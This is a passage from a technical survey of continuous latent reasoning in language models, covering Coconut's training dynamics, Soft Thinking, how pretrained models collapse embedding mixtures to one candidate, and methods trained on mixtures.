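Ștefănescu's single-branch edits come closer to the removal test. They had an effect only at the final readout step, which counts against the theory, because the construction predicts that the branch's descendants should change in the next thought. But the model may have recovered the branch from the question, or it may store the nodes that drive the search in directions that the edit didn't touch. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to remove each frontier node in turn from an intermediate thought, block the routes by which the model could recover it, and track its descendants and those of the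 other nodes on every question. No published experiment seems to do all of this.

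## How training from scratch comes to keep several branches

Each training question for Coconut comes with one worked solution. For the six-node graph, that solution runs from A to C to E, so B never appears as a target. Yet in two-layer models trained from scratch, the first thought also gives substantial weight to nodes like B.

Training from scratch leads a model to keep several branches partly because, when it can't tell which branch is right, it gets the lowest average loss by splitting its probability between them. The vector that encodes this split becomes the next input. Suppose the target is node B on half of such questions and node C on the other half. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the target. If the model gives each node 50 percent, its loss is always 0.69. If it gives one of them 99 percent, its loss is 0.01 half the time and 4.61 otherwise,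 for an average of 2.31.

This argument identifies the best prediction at one step, but it doesn't show that training finds that prediction or that the branches persist through later steps. Zhu and colleagues studied both questions in their September 2025 follow-up.

### A model with one adjustable strength

They derive how training changes a simplified version of their two-layer transformer. They assume the first layer already copies each edge's source and target onto its edge token, and study only the second layer, without its MLP. They also replace softmax attention with linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights.

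Training has two stages. In the thought-generation stage, the model produces some thoughts without any target, and the loss then compares its next thought with the next node on the written path. In the prediction stage, the model learns to turn the last thought into an answer.

During thought generation, the model has to learn only one number per node, the index-matching logit μ. It sets how strongly a thought attends to an edge when the thought holds that edge's source. If the thought doesn't hold the source, the edge gets no attention. The μ values all start at zero and stay equal because the analysis averages over all relabellings of the nodes, so they act as a single number.

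Let K be the number of nodes in the current thought, and let d_v be the number of edges that lead from those nodes to node v. The score of v as the next node is

score(v) = (1/√K) × (s_v + μ d_v)

where s_v is 1 if the thought already holds v and 0 otherwise. A softmax over these scores gives the model's prediction.

This formula doesn't depend on where the destination is, so the simplified model can only learn local search. Zhu and colleagues chose this modest goal because even a twelve-layer transformer had trouble predicting shortest paths of three or four links.

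### Why the logit stops growing

Under gradient descent with very small steps, μ changes at the rate

dμ/dt = α/(n√K) × (d* − F(μ))

Here α is the learning rate, n is the number of nodes in the graph, and d* is the value of d for the correct next node. F(μ) is the average of d over all nodes, weighted by the probability the model gives each node. Training therefore raises μ while the correct node has more incoming edges than this average, and lowers μ when it has fewer.

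As μ grows, the predictions shift towards the nodes with the most incoming edges, and F rises towards the largest d in the graph. If the correct node has fewer incoming edges than the maximum, F reaches d* at some finite μ, and μ stops growing. If the correct node has the maximum, F stays below d*, and μ grows without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of the training time.

For example, adding the edge C → D to the six-node graph gives D two incoming edges from the nodes in the first thought (A, B and C), while E, the correct next node, has one. The table gives the predicted probabilities in percent for several values of μ.

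| μ | D | E | B and C together | A | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 42.7 | 21.3 | 12.0 |
| 0.89 | 21.1 | 12.7 | 45.1 | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 79.2 | 4.4 | 15.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 98.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training stops at μ = 0.89, where the average d of the predicted nodes is exactly 1. At μ = 10, the model would assign almost all its probability to D, and its loss on E would rise from 2.1 to 5.8.

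A real training set contains many graphs, which all share a single μ. This μ still stays bounded if, on some questions, a wrong node has more incoming edges than the right one. Such questions are probably common in ProsQA, where Cheng and Zhang found that nodes on the way to the right answer tend to have fewer incoming edges than the alternatives.

Zhu and colleagues contrast this bound with earlier analyses of transformers without continuous thoughts, where attention logits keep growing logarithmically as training continues. Their equation gives the same growth when the input is a written token. A written token represents one node, and each possible next node has exactly one edge from it. No candidate therefore has more edges than the correct one, so μ never stops growing.

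However, unlimited growth in μ doesn't necessarily select one branch. If B and C each have one incoming edge, their scores are equal at any μ. With linear attention, even unequal branches remain in the thought itself. Each edge adds the same amount, so the next thought in the example always holds twice as much of D as of E, even as growing μ concentrates the softmax probabilities on D.

The bound matters more in an ordinary transformer, which also uses softmax inside attention, because a large logit can turn a small difference between branches into nearly all the attention going to one of them. Suppose a thought holds B with weight 0.6 and C with weight 0.5, and an edge's score is μ times the weight of its source. With μ = 5, the scores are 3 and 2.5, and attention splits 62 to 38 between B's edge and C's. With μ = 50, the scores are 30 and 25, and B's edge gets 99.3 percent.

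### Learning to use the last thought

In the prediction stage, two strengths determine the answer. One, μ_A, multiplies the weight w_v of each node in the last thought. The other, μ_R, raises the scores of the two candidates:

score(v) = μ_A w_v + μ_R × (1 if v is a candidate, 0 otherwise)

Zhu and colleagues prove that both strengths grow without limit while their ratio μ_R/μ_A settles at a fixed value. This value is the smallest weight that a correct candidate has in the training set, plus the largest amount by which any other reached node in that set outweighs the correct candidate.

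Suppose these are 0.3 and 0.4, so the ratio is 0.7. On a hard question, E might have weight 0.3 and D weight 0.7. With μ_A = 1 and μ_R = 0.7, E scores 1.0, while D scores 0.7 from the thought alone and F scores 0.7 as a candidate alone. The model answers correctly although the thought holds more than twice as much of D as of E. Zhu and colleagues show that this also holds on new graphs if the imbalance is no worse than in training. The branches in a thought therefore don't need equal weights, but the correct branch must keep some weight until the end.

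### Tracking the logit during training

To test the theory, Zhu and colleagues trained a full two-layer model from scratch, with ordinary softmax attention. They shuffled the node labels to match the symmetry in their analysis. The first stage of the curriculum lasted 150 passes over the data, and each later stage lasted 25. The finished model answered 96.2 percent of the test questions correctly.

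The stand-in for μ was how much higher the second layer's attention logits were on frontier edges than on other edges. For the first thought, this difference rose steadily and levelled off at about 60 after some 125 passes. In the second stage, the model needed far fewer passes to develop a positive difference for the second thought. The pattern also appeared in the third and fourth thoughts before the model had trained on more than two thoughts, so the model can evidently reuse a search step once it has learned it.

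They also trained a model with a different loss that rewards the total probability of all frontier nodes instead of the probability of the correct one. The theory predicts unlimited growth under this loss, because favouring the wrong frontier node is not penalised. The first-thought difference indeed grew much faster and showed no sign of levelling off after 150 passes.

The theorem predicts no plateau for the first thought, though Zhu and colleagues take the plateau and the contrast as confirmation of it. Only the start node has been reached at that point, so each of its neighbours has exactly one edge from the reached set. The correct neighbour therefore always has the maximum number of such edges, and in that case the theorem predicts that μ grows without limit.

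In the simplified model, the two losses have the same gradient at this step. All m neighbours of the start node have equal probabilities, so their total probability is m times that of the correct one, and the losses differ only by the constant ln m. Something outside the theory must therefore cause the difference between the measured curves.

The optimiser may be responsible. AdamW, which Zhu and colleagues used, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. When the loss names one neighbour per question, the gradients stay large because the model's predictions are still often wrong, so a small, steady gradient on μ has little effect. When any frontier node counts as correct, all the gradients shrink together and AdamW scales them back up. This explanation is a guess. Repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent would test it.

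The theorem does predict a difference between the losses at later thoughts, where nodes can have several incoming edges from the reached set, but the measured curves were closer together there. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to practical factors, such as mixing data from several stages and passing gradients through earlier thoughts. The model with the alternative loss also scored 99.0 percent, so levelling off at the first thought isn't necessary for accurate search.

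The analysis is still useful because it shows how local search can arise from single-path training and why favoring one branch can raise the loss. There is weaker evidence that a bounded logit is what preserves the branches in trained models.

### The unexplained preference for optimal nodes

Trained models favour the optimal nodes on the frontier, even with Coconut-BFS, where the target at each stage is a random frontier node. Zhu and colleagues left the explanation to a future study of training dynamics.

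Their follow-up is such a study, but it doesn't explain the preference. In its formula, nodes on the same frontier differ only in their number of incoming edges. After one thought, each has one incoming edge, so the formula predicts equal weights, but the trained models already favour the optimal node. At later steps, the formula gives more weight to nodes with many incoming edges. Optimal nodes in ProsQA tend to have fewer, so if anything the formula predicts a bias against them.

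The follow-up also uses the name Coconut-BFS for a different loss, which rewards the total probability on the frontier. Suppose the frontier is B and C. Under the original loss, which draws one of them at random as the target, a 50–50 split has an average loss of 0.69 and a 99–1 split has 2.31, so training pushes the model to keep both. Under the total-probability loss, both splits have a loss of zero, so the model can drop either branch without raising its loss. Results for one version therefore may not hold for the other.

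The preference could come from the final answers, which Coconut-BFS also trains on. In the prediction formula, the correct candidate scores higher than the unreachable one by μ_A times the correct candidate's weight in the last thought. Increasing that weight lowers the loss, and the gradient passes back through the earlier thoughts to the nodes that lead to the answer. The theory omits this effect because it treats the thoughts as fixed during the prediction stage. Optimal nodes also tend to have more outgoing edges, which could be another cause.

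The existing curriculum would allow a simple test of whether training on final answers causes the preference. All solutions in this dataset have three or four links, so a Coconut-BFS model isn't trained on final answers before its fourth stage. If the preference appears only from that stage on, the answers are probably the cause, but they can't be if it appears earlier.

### What stronger supervision changes

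Coconut has no training targets for its latent thoughts, but other methods do. Cui and colleagues applied their test of 100 sampled answers to four methods on arithmetic problems, with all the reasoning done in latent steps. They class Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised, and SIM-CoT and CoLaR as strongly supervised. The Coconut row shows results for their improved version of the method.

| Method | Supervision | Different answers, GPT-2 | Pass@100 (%), GPT-2 | Different answers, Llama | Pass@100 (%), Llama |
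|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | weak | 15.84 | 69.1 | 10.0 | 59.0 |
| CODI | weak | 12.96 | 70.4 | 6.39 | 73.8 |
| SIM-CoT | strong | 13.57 | 69.6 | 7.46 | 72.9 |
| CoLaR | strong | 3.21 | 23.3 | 7.63 | 33.2 |

They infer that the more strongly a model is supervised, the more it relies on its thoughts instead of shortcuts, but the less room it has for alternatives.

The contrast between Coconut and CoLaR on GPT-2 fits this account, but much of the rest of the table doesn't. CODI gives fewer distinct answers than SIM-CoT on both models, despite its weaker supervision. Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI relies more on shortcuts, which limits its exploration. On Llama, CoLaR gives more distinct answers than either CODI or SIM-CoT. The four methods also differ in many ways besides the strength of their supervision.

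Another of their experiments suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. They changed Coconut's curriculum for GPT-2 on ProsQA in two ways, without adding any targets for the thoughts. They mixed earlier stages into later ones, and in the early stages they trained the model to predict only the next step instead of the whole remaining solution. With both changes, the model scored 93.6 percent normally but 4.4 percent when they corrupted its thoughts with noise. With either change alone, accuracy under noise stayed above 93 percent. Random guessing would score far above 4.4 percent, so the noise must also have disrupted the format of the answer, but the model clearly depended on its thoughts.

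Zhu and colleagues used both these features when training from scratch. Each stage of their curriculum trains the model to predict only the next node, and they mixed in earlier stages with probability 0.1. Part of the difference between from-scratch and fine-tuned models may therefore come from the curriculum rather than pretraining. Nobody seems to have checked whether the thoughts of Cui and colleagues' modified GPT-2 hold several branches.

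The kind of target matters as well as its strength. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) distinguishes direct supervision, in which the written solution defines each latent vector, from indirect supervision, in which it doesn't. In the paper's own direct method, each vector is the average embedding of a few consecutive tokens from the solution, and the model learns to predict those tokens. The training inputs are these averages from the written solution, so the model never has to continue from a mixture it produced itself. In Coconut, the model does this at every step after the first, so its layers can learn to expand several nodes at once.

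Yerram and colleagues found that both kinds of supervision work reasonably well on short arithmetic solutions. On solutions of about 350 tokens, the better of the two methods they compared reached only around 40 percent of the accuracy of written reasoning. They didn't measure how many alternatives the models kept.

Each of their averages comes from a single solution, so it contains no rival branches. *MUX* (2026) trains each latent token on a weighted mix of a span of tokens, and proves that standard weightings preserve all the information in the span. It also proves that a model which feeds back such mixtures can perform exact breadth-first search. This requires the span to list the frontier, which an ordinary written solution doesn't do.

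### Training on several correct paths

If training on a single path leaves the alternatives implicit, training on several might help the model keep them. This has worked most clearly on a synthetic task from Gozeten and colleagues, where each training target spreads its probability over several partial solutions, including ones that turn out to be wrong.

Results on ordinary arithmetic are less encouraging. *Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought in Multi-Step and Multi-Chain Reasoning* introduced a set of 100,000 school arithmetic examples with two to five distinct solutions per question, and a matrix multiplication task in which different groupings of a product give the same result. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Coconut and CODI gained nothing from the additional valid solutions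 in these experiments.

Kim and colleagues repeated the test with CODI on GPT-2. They sampled ten written solutions per training question and kept those with the right answer. They then measured single-attempt accuracy and pass@512, the chance that at least one of 512 sampled answers is correct. The table averages results over three benchmarks in each group.

| Training of CODI | Arithmetic, pass@512 | Arithmetic, one attempt | Advanced maths, pass@512 | Advanced maths, one attempt |
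|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 52.3 | 29.0 | 28.4 | 3.8 |
| Several solutions | 52.0 | 27.4 | 37.0 | 3.5 |

Extra solutions barely changed pass@512 on arithmetic but raised it by 8.6 points on advanced mathematics. CODI computes one fixed set of thoughts per question and samples only the answer, so those thoughts may have come to support more alternatives. However, single-attempt accuracy fell slightly in both groups. When accuracy is under 4 percent per attempt, a model that spreads its guesses more widely would also find more correct answers in 512 tries.

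Kim and colleagues' own method instead learns a probability distribution over whole sequences of latent vectors and draws a new sequence for each attempt, so no single sequence has to hold every path. It scored 54.7 percent on arithmetic and 39.8 percent on advanced mathematics. When they drew one sequence per question and reused it for all 512 answers, the scores fell only to 54.0 and 38.5 percent. Most of the variety therefore came from sampling the answer rather than from using different latent sequences.

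They also tested whether a model can use an average of two correct solutions. They took pairs of written solutions with the same number of steps and the same number of tokens in each step, averaged their embeddings position by position, and gave the result to a model that normally reasons in words. It answered correctly 99.99 percent of the time. When the second solution came from a different question, accuracy fell to 44.33 percent. But the model could have copied the answer from the last step without following either solution, because two correct solutions to one problem end in the same number, and averaging identical embeddings leaves them unchanged.

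## Why pretrained language models reduce a mixture to one candidate

The models that keep several branches are small and were trained from scratch on graphs. Pretrained language models learn from text one token at a time, so their training doesn't teach them to treat a single input as two words at once. Researchers can mix word embeddings, feed the mixture into a pretrained model and follow it through the layers to test whether the model can handle both words.

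### Soft Thinking

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, turned such mixtures into a way of reasoning. At each step, the program feeds back a soft token, the same kind of input that Gozeten and colleagues used in CoT2. If p(k) is the probability of token k and e(k) is its embedding, then

next input = Σ p(k) × e(k), summed over all tokens k

If the model gives token B a probability of 60 percent and token C 40 percent, the next input is 0.6b + 0.4c, where b and c are the tokens' embeddings. The program keeps only the most probable tokens and rescales their weights. When the marker that ends the reasoning becomes the most probable token, the model writes its answer in ordinary words. The method needs no training. Zhang and colleagues preferred embeddings to Coconut's hidden vectors because models with more than about seven billion parameters usually have separate input and output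 matrices, so their first layer hasn't been trained on inputs that resemble final hidden vectors.

Soft Thinking also argues that its method follows many paths at once. The probability of an answer is an average over every possible next token, and computing it exactly would take a separate run for each token, with the number of runs multiplying at every step. The method instead averages the inputs and runs the model once. If the right answer has probability 0.9 after token B and 0.1 after token C, an even mixture of B and C should give it probability 0.5.

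This works only if the model's response to a mixture is the average of its responses to the parts. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same standard for models that fill in several missing words in parallel. By that standard, a soft token preserves uncertainty if the model's prediction from it matches the average of the predictions from the words it represents.

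Zhang and colleagues report that Soft Thinking raised the average accuracy of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, from 83.8 to 86.3 percent on four mathematics and science tests. Nearly two thirds of that gain comes from an improvement of about two problems on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same model and found slightly lower accuracy with soft tokens on both tests they tried: 96.8 against 97.1 percent at best on MATH500, and 76.3 against 77.3 percent on AIME 2024.

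### How little there is to mix

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also applied the logit lens to five layers of QwQ-32B every 50 steps, during both Soft Thinking and ordinary reasoning, and measured the entropy of the resulting token distributions. If the model kept several candidates, entropy should be higher with soft tokens. Instead, it was almost identical in the two modes, high in the early and middle layers and close to zero at the last.

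Those two runs produced different text, so the researchers next changed a single token. At one step of a Soft Thinking run, they replaced the soft token with the embedding of its most probable word and kept everything before it the same. The hidden vectors barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The main curves come from only five problems, not the 500 given in their captions, but the appendix repeats the measurements on full test sets.

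This experiment provides little evidence about whether QwQ-32B discards mixtures, because Soft Thinking rarely gives it a real one. The weights that formed the soft tokens had an average entropy of just 0.18 nats, which corresponds to about 1.2 effective candidates. For two words, that is a split of roughly 96 to 4. If the two embeddings are perpendicular, such a mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the top word before it enters the first layer. A network that preserved mixtures perfectly would therefore score about as high as QwQ-32B did.

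In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison over nearly a million steps of QwQ-32B's reasoning. They computed the next-word prediction from the soft token, from its top word alone and from its second word alone. The soft token's prediction was usually almost the same as the top word's and often as different as possible from the second word's. This result is open to the same doubt because the soft tokens used natural weights.

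### Balanced mixtures

Wu and colleagues therefore built mixtures with more equal weights. They picked steps where the top two words led to very different predictions and set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. At each layer, they used the logit lens to list the ten highest-scoring words for the mixture and the five highest-scoring words for each word alone, so the mixture's list was long enough to include every word from the other two lists.

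In the first two or three layers, the mixture's list came to include more words from both sets. After that, the first word's share rose to 100 percent while the second word's share fell, though not to zero, because the two sets had some words in common. A lead of 0.6 to 0.4 was enough to decide the outcome within one pass through the network.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the top 3, 10 or 15 words equal weight. They report that by the middle layers, the hidden vectors still became almost the same as those for the top word alone. Since the weights were equal, the model must have inferred the top word from the earlier text. But the measurement may exaggerate the effect. The logit lens gives spread-out distributions in the middle layers whatever the input, and two spread-out distributions look alike even if the vectors behind them differ. The extra words had some effect, since with three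 equally weighted words, QwQ-32B's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 97.1 to 94.0 percent and its solutions became a quarter longer.

To find out where the collapse comes from, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran their equal mixtures of random tokens through checkpoints of Pythia-1B from throughout its training. In the fully trained model, entropy dropped sharply in the last layers, regardless of how many tokens were in the mixture. Final-layer entropy started near its maximum and fell gradually during training. The researchers conclude that training a model to predict the next token causes it to commit to one candidate.

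This is plausible, but the experiment lacks a comparison with single tokens. An untrained network's predictions are maximally uncertain for every input, and training sharpens them for single tokens too, so entropy could fall simply because the model is learning to predict. A result from Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also counts against next-token training as the whole cause, because their small from-scratch models kept several options even when first trained on written solutions.

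### A loop that favours the leader

If the top word dominates one prediction, the next mixture consists mostly of words that could follow it, and the alternatives are not continued. Wu and colleagues call this the "Greedy Pitfall". They joined the top words from Soft Thinking and found that the resulting text was closer to the output of greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, than sampled text was.

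Their remedy adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the weights at each step. With this noise added, the highest-scoring word is a fair sample from the original probabilities. The table gives average accuracy in percent over eight tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Greedy words | Sampled words | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
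| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Plain Soft Thinking did worse than sampling words on all three models. With noise it did slightly better, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. But the noise changes which word has the largest weight in the mixture, so a model that used only that word would also benefit.

Kim and colleagues found that the plain method produces little variety in answers. They sampled 512 answers to each GSM8K arithmetic problem from GPT-2. A single attempt was right 48.4 percent of the time, and at least one of the 512 was right on 48.5 percent of problems. With ordinary written reasoning, the figures were 47.5 and 89.5 percent. A search that compared several solutions and chose the best would also give the same answer every time, but it should be right much more often than a single written attempt, and the plain method was not. Adding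 noise to the plain method raised the share of problems with at least one right answer to 81.6 percent and left single-attempt accuracy at 48.4 percent.

### Measuring what survives

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, tests mixtures with questions whose answers are obvious. For example, Backour fills the blank in "What color is [blank]?" with one vector that is half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", then measures the next-word probabilities. If the model averaged its responses to the three words, it would give red 50 percent and green and blue 25 percent each. Over six sets of words and ten wordings of the question, the answer was 99.5 percent red.

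Backour then tried 325 proportions on two recent open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. Nearly all of them produced an almost pure colour, with abrupt changes along narrow boundaries. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports more gradual behaviour. Models treated a blend of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and blends of logical operators such as "and" and "or" had truth values between true and false. The animal result is weak evidence, since cats and dogs are both animals. Whether the models said the blend meowed depended on its position between the two words, but a sharp boundary would produce the same result.

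To follow a mixture through the layers, Backour uses two words with weights w and 1 − w. Let h(w) be the resulting hidden vector, so that h(1) comes from the first word alone and h(0) from the second. The recovered weight is

α(w) = (h(w) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

α(w) measures how far h(w) has moved along the line from h(0) to h(1). At w = 0.6, α(w) is 0.6 if the network preserves the mixture and close to 1 if it reduces the mixture to the leading word. The preservation score is the average gap between α(w) and w over many values of w, rescaled so that the score is 1 if α(w) always equals w and 0 if α(w) jumps from 0 to 1 at w = 0.5.

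The test set has 1,000 questions about properties such as colour, temperature and size, with pairs like "lava" and "fridge". For each trained model, Backour also tested five copies of the same architecture with random weights. These are the scores at the final layer.

| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
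| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.249 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.227 | 0.581 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

If the weights are spread evenly, a hard switch to one candidate gives an average error of 0.25 in the recovered weight. The error is about 0.22 in Qwen3.5-27B and 0.10 in its untrained copies. The architecture alone distorts mixtures somewhat, training makes the distortion much worse, and larger models distort mixtures more than smaller ones. This test is better evidence than the entropy curves because it uses balanced mixtures and compares them with what each word does alone.

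Some of the loss, though, occurs because a trained model has to separate lava from a fridge to answer that one is hot and the other cold, while an untrained network has no such distinction to make. The score also measures distortion, not lost information. If α(0.6) were 0.95 and α(0.7) were 0.97, the model would treat both mixtures as the first word, but a precise enough probe could still tell them apart. The projection also measures only one direction, so it would miss a second candidate that the network had moved to another.

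### Why perfect layers would not be enough

Backour's second result concerns the softmax. Even if the layers preserved mixtures perfectly, so that the logits for a mixture were exact averages of the logits for its parts, the probabilities would not be averages, because the softmax exponentiates the logits before normalizing them.

In the colour test, if each word alone gave its own colour a lead of 10 logits over the other two, that colour would have a probability of 99.99 percent. In the 50–25–25 mixture, red's logit would then be 2.5 higher than the others, and its probability would be 86 percent instead of 50. To reach 99.5 percent this way, each word alone would need a lead of about 24 logits, so the layers probably contribute to the collapse as well.

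In Soft Thinking, these distorted probabilities become the weights of the next mixture, so the distortion can build up. Suppose two long chains of nodes start at B and C, and the model follows both with a soft token. Let w be the weight on B's chain, and let u = 2w − 1, which is 1 when all the weight is on B's chain, −1 when it is all on C's, and 0 when it is split evenly.

Now run the model on each chain separately. Let Δ_B be the log-odds it gives to B's next node over C's next node when it sees only B's chain, and Δ_C the same log-odds when it sees only C's. Under the assumption of perfect layers, the mixture's log-odds are the weighted average

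w Δ_B + (1 − w) Δ_C = b + L u

where b = (Δ_B + Δ_C)/2 and L = (Δ_B − Δ_C)/2. The first number, b, is a preference that both chains share. The second, L, measures how strongly they disagree about what comes next. The softmax turns log-odds of x into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and writing that probability in terms of u gives

u(t+1) = tanh((b + L u(t))/2)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so if b is 0, each step multiplies a small imbalance by about L/2. The imbalance therefore grows if L is above the threshold of 2 and shrinks if L is below it.

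With b = 0, each chain alone gives its own next node a probability of 98 percent when L = 4 and 73 percent when L = 1. Starting from u = 0.1, a split of 55 to 45, the first step with L = 4 raises u to tanh(0.2) = 0.197, a split of about 60 to 40. The table shows the weight on B's chain in percent.

| Step | L = 4, from 55 | L = 1, from 55 | L = 1, from 70 | L = 1, from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 30.0 |
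| 1 | 59.9 | 52.5 | 59.9 | 40.1 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 51.2 | 54.9 | 45.1 |
| 3 | 81.8 | 50.6 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 92.7 | 50.3 | 51.2 | 48.8 |
| 5 | 96.8 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| 6 | 97.7 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 49.7 |

With L = 4, B's chain has nearly all the weight after five steps, although nothing about the graph favoured it. With L = 1, both chains survive, but mixtures that began at 70 to 30 and 30 to 70 end up less than a percentage point apart, which erases whatever the model had learned about which chain was more promising. Backour proves that both outcomes also occur when L changes from step to step, as long as it stays clearly above or clearly below 2.

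The first case matters most for a search, because L is large when the branches lead to different outcomes, which are the ones worth keeping separate.

The formula assumes that only two tokens compete at each step and that the layers pass the mixture on linearly. Backour's measurements show that the second assumption does not hold for real layers. To study the softmax alone, Backour ran Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B on the two pure branches for 50 steps and averaged only their logits. L was above 2 most of the time, b was much smaller, and mixtures that started slightly above or below an even split moved quickly to opposite extremes. Backour also divided the measured values of L by a temperature and found that the behaviour changed at about L = 2, but this adds little evidence because the formula itself produced those trajectories.

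A single fix for all contexts is unlikely to work. Softer weights reduce L, but too much softening leads to the second kind of failure. Backour proves that an exact correction for a mixture of K tokens can need at least K − 1 numbers that depend on the context. The proof assumes that the context can shift the mixture in every possible direction, but nobody has measured whether it can.

Coconut avoids this loop because it feeds back the hidden vector without a softmax. Its layers can still favour one candidate, and the fine-tuned versions show that a model may also learn not to use the vector at all.

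### Models trained on mixtures

None of the models in these experiments were trained on mixtures. Deng and colleagues argue that a model can learn to use them. Their method, Latent-SFT, first trains a copy of the model to compress each short stretch of a written solution into a weighted average of token embeddings. The model must be able to write the rest of the solution from these averages. The main model then learns to produce the averages itself, and Latent-SFT adds Gumbel noise to the targets so that it doesn't memorise them.

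The table compares the averaging method with written reasoning and with a version that uses raw hidden vectors instead of averages. It gives accuracy in percent and then the average number of reasoning steps, counting each written token as one step.

| Model and test | Written | Hidden vectors | Averages of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, four arithmetic tests | 53.8 / 57 | 47.7 / 10 | 55.8 / 10 |
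| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 73.8 / 2,766 | 67.8 / 698 | 79.8 / 759 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 17.7 / 4,016 | 7.8 / 1,509 | 19.2 / 1,484 |

On the arithmetic tests, ten averages did the work of 57 written tokens. That would be hard to explain if the model used only the top word of each. In one example, the top words form a meaningless string of digits and symbols, yet the model gives the right answer. Pretrained models can evidently learn to get more than one token out of a mixture. (The AIME comparison is less fair than it looks, because Deng and colleagues limited reasoning to about 4,000 tokens and must have cut off many of the written solutions.)

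However, as in Yerram and colleagues' method, the tokens in each average come from a single solution, so the average doesn't combine rival solutions. *SuperThoughts* (2026) also combines tokens from only one solution. It trains a model to read two consecutive tokens from a single vector and predict the next two. Deng and colleagues' evidence for rival solutions is the effective number of chains, but overlap can inflate this number.

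*Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to mixing real alternatives. At each step, it draws several tokens, usually three, independently from the model's probabilities and feeds back a combination of their embeddings. This input is a mixture unless all the draws agree, in which case it is an ordinary token. Because the draws are random, the researchers can calculate the probability of a whole chain of mixtures and train the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards chains that end in a correct answer.

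A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 41.6 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 37.7 percent after the same training with ordinary tokens. The gap was wider when the models had many attempts at each problem. On AIME 2025, the mixture model solved about 55 percent of problems at least once in 1,024 tries, while the ordinary-token model levelled off at around 40 percent.

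However, most of the single-attempt gain came without training on mixtures. The original model averaged 35.8 percent with ordinary tokens and 40.5 percent when it received mixtures without being trained on them. Part of that difference comes from the limit of 4,096 tokens, because mixtures shorten the reasoning. With a limit of 5,120 tokens, the original model reached 39.6 percent with ordinary tokens.

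Tang and colleagues also found that weighting the three drawn tokens by their probabilities worked no better than weighting them equally. They take this as a sign that the important thing is to include diverse paths. But the weights would also make no difference if the model used the context to choose one of the three tokens. Such a model would still find varied answers over many attempts, because each attempt draws different tokens. Running the trained model with only one of the three tokens fed back at each step would show how much the other two contribute.

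### Mixed words and mixed reasoning

Even a perfectly preserved mixture might not amount to a search. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked at the steps where QwQ-32B was most uncertain and found that the competing tokens were mainly punctuation marks or prepositions. A soft token that combines "(" and "{", for example, represents two ways to write the same formula. The researchers suggest that useful parallel reasoning would have to combine whole strategies.

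A sample in Multiplex Thinking, from a problem about cars choosing lanes, includes mixtures of "occupied" with "used" and "approach" with "arrive". These are different wordings of the same thought, so dropping one loses nothing. Other mixtures include words like "But" and "Because", which could start different arguments, so some steps may be real choices between lines of reasoning.

In ordinary text, a line of reasoning runs over many tokens, and a sequence of soft tokens, each a mixture of ordinary tokens, doesn't record which tokens belong to the same line. Suppose one line of reasoning says that x is 2 and its square is 4, and another says that x is 3 and its square is 9. The first soft token is half "2" and half "3", and a later one is half "4" and half "9". The same two mixtures would also fit two lines that pair 2 with 9 and 3 with 4. This problem doesn't show up in the version of ProsQA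 that Zhu and colleagues used, because every node is one token, so a mixture of tokens is also a mixture of branches.

*Superposed Decoding* (2024) uses mixtures to write several drafts of a text in one pass, and it faces a version of this difficulty. At each step, the program feeds the model a weighted average of the drafts' latest tokens, and the model returns a single set of next-word probabilities for all of them. To decide which word continues which draft, the program keeps each draft as ordinary text and uses separate tables of common word sequences.
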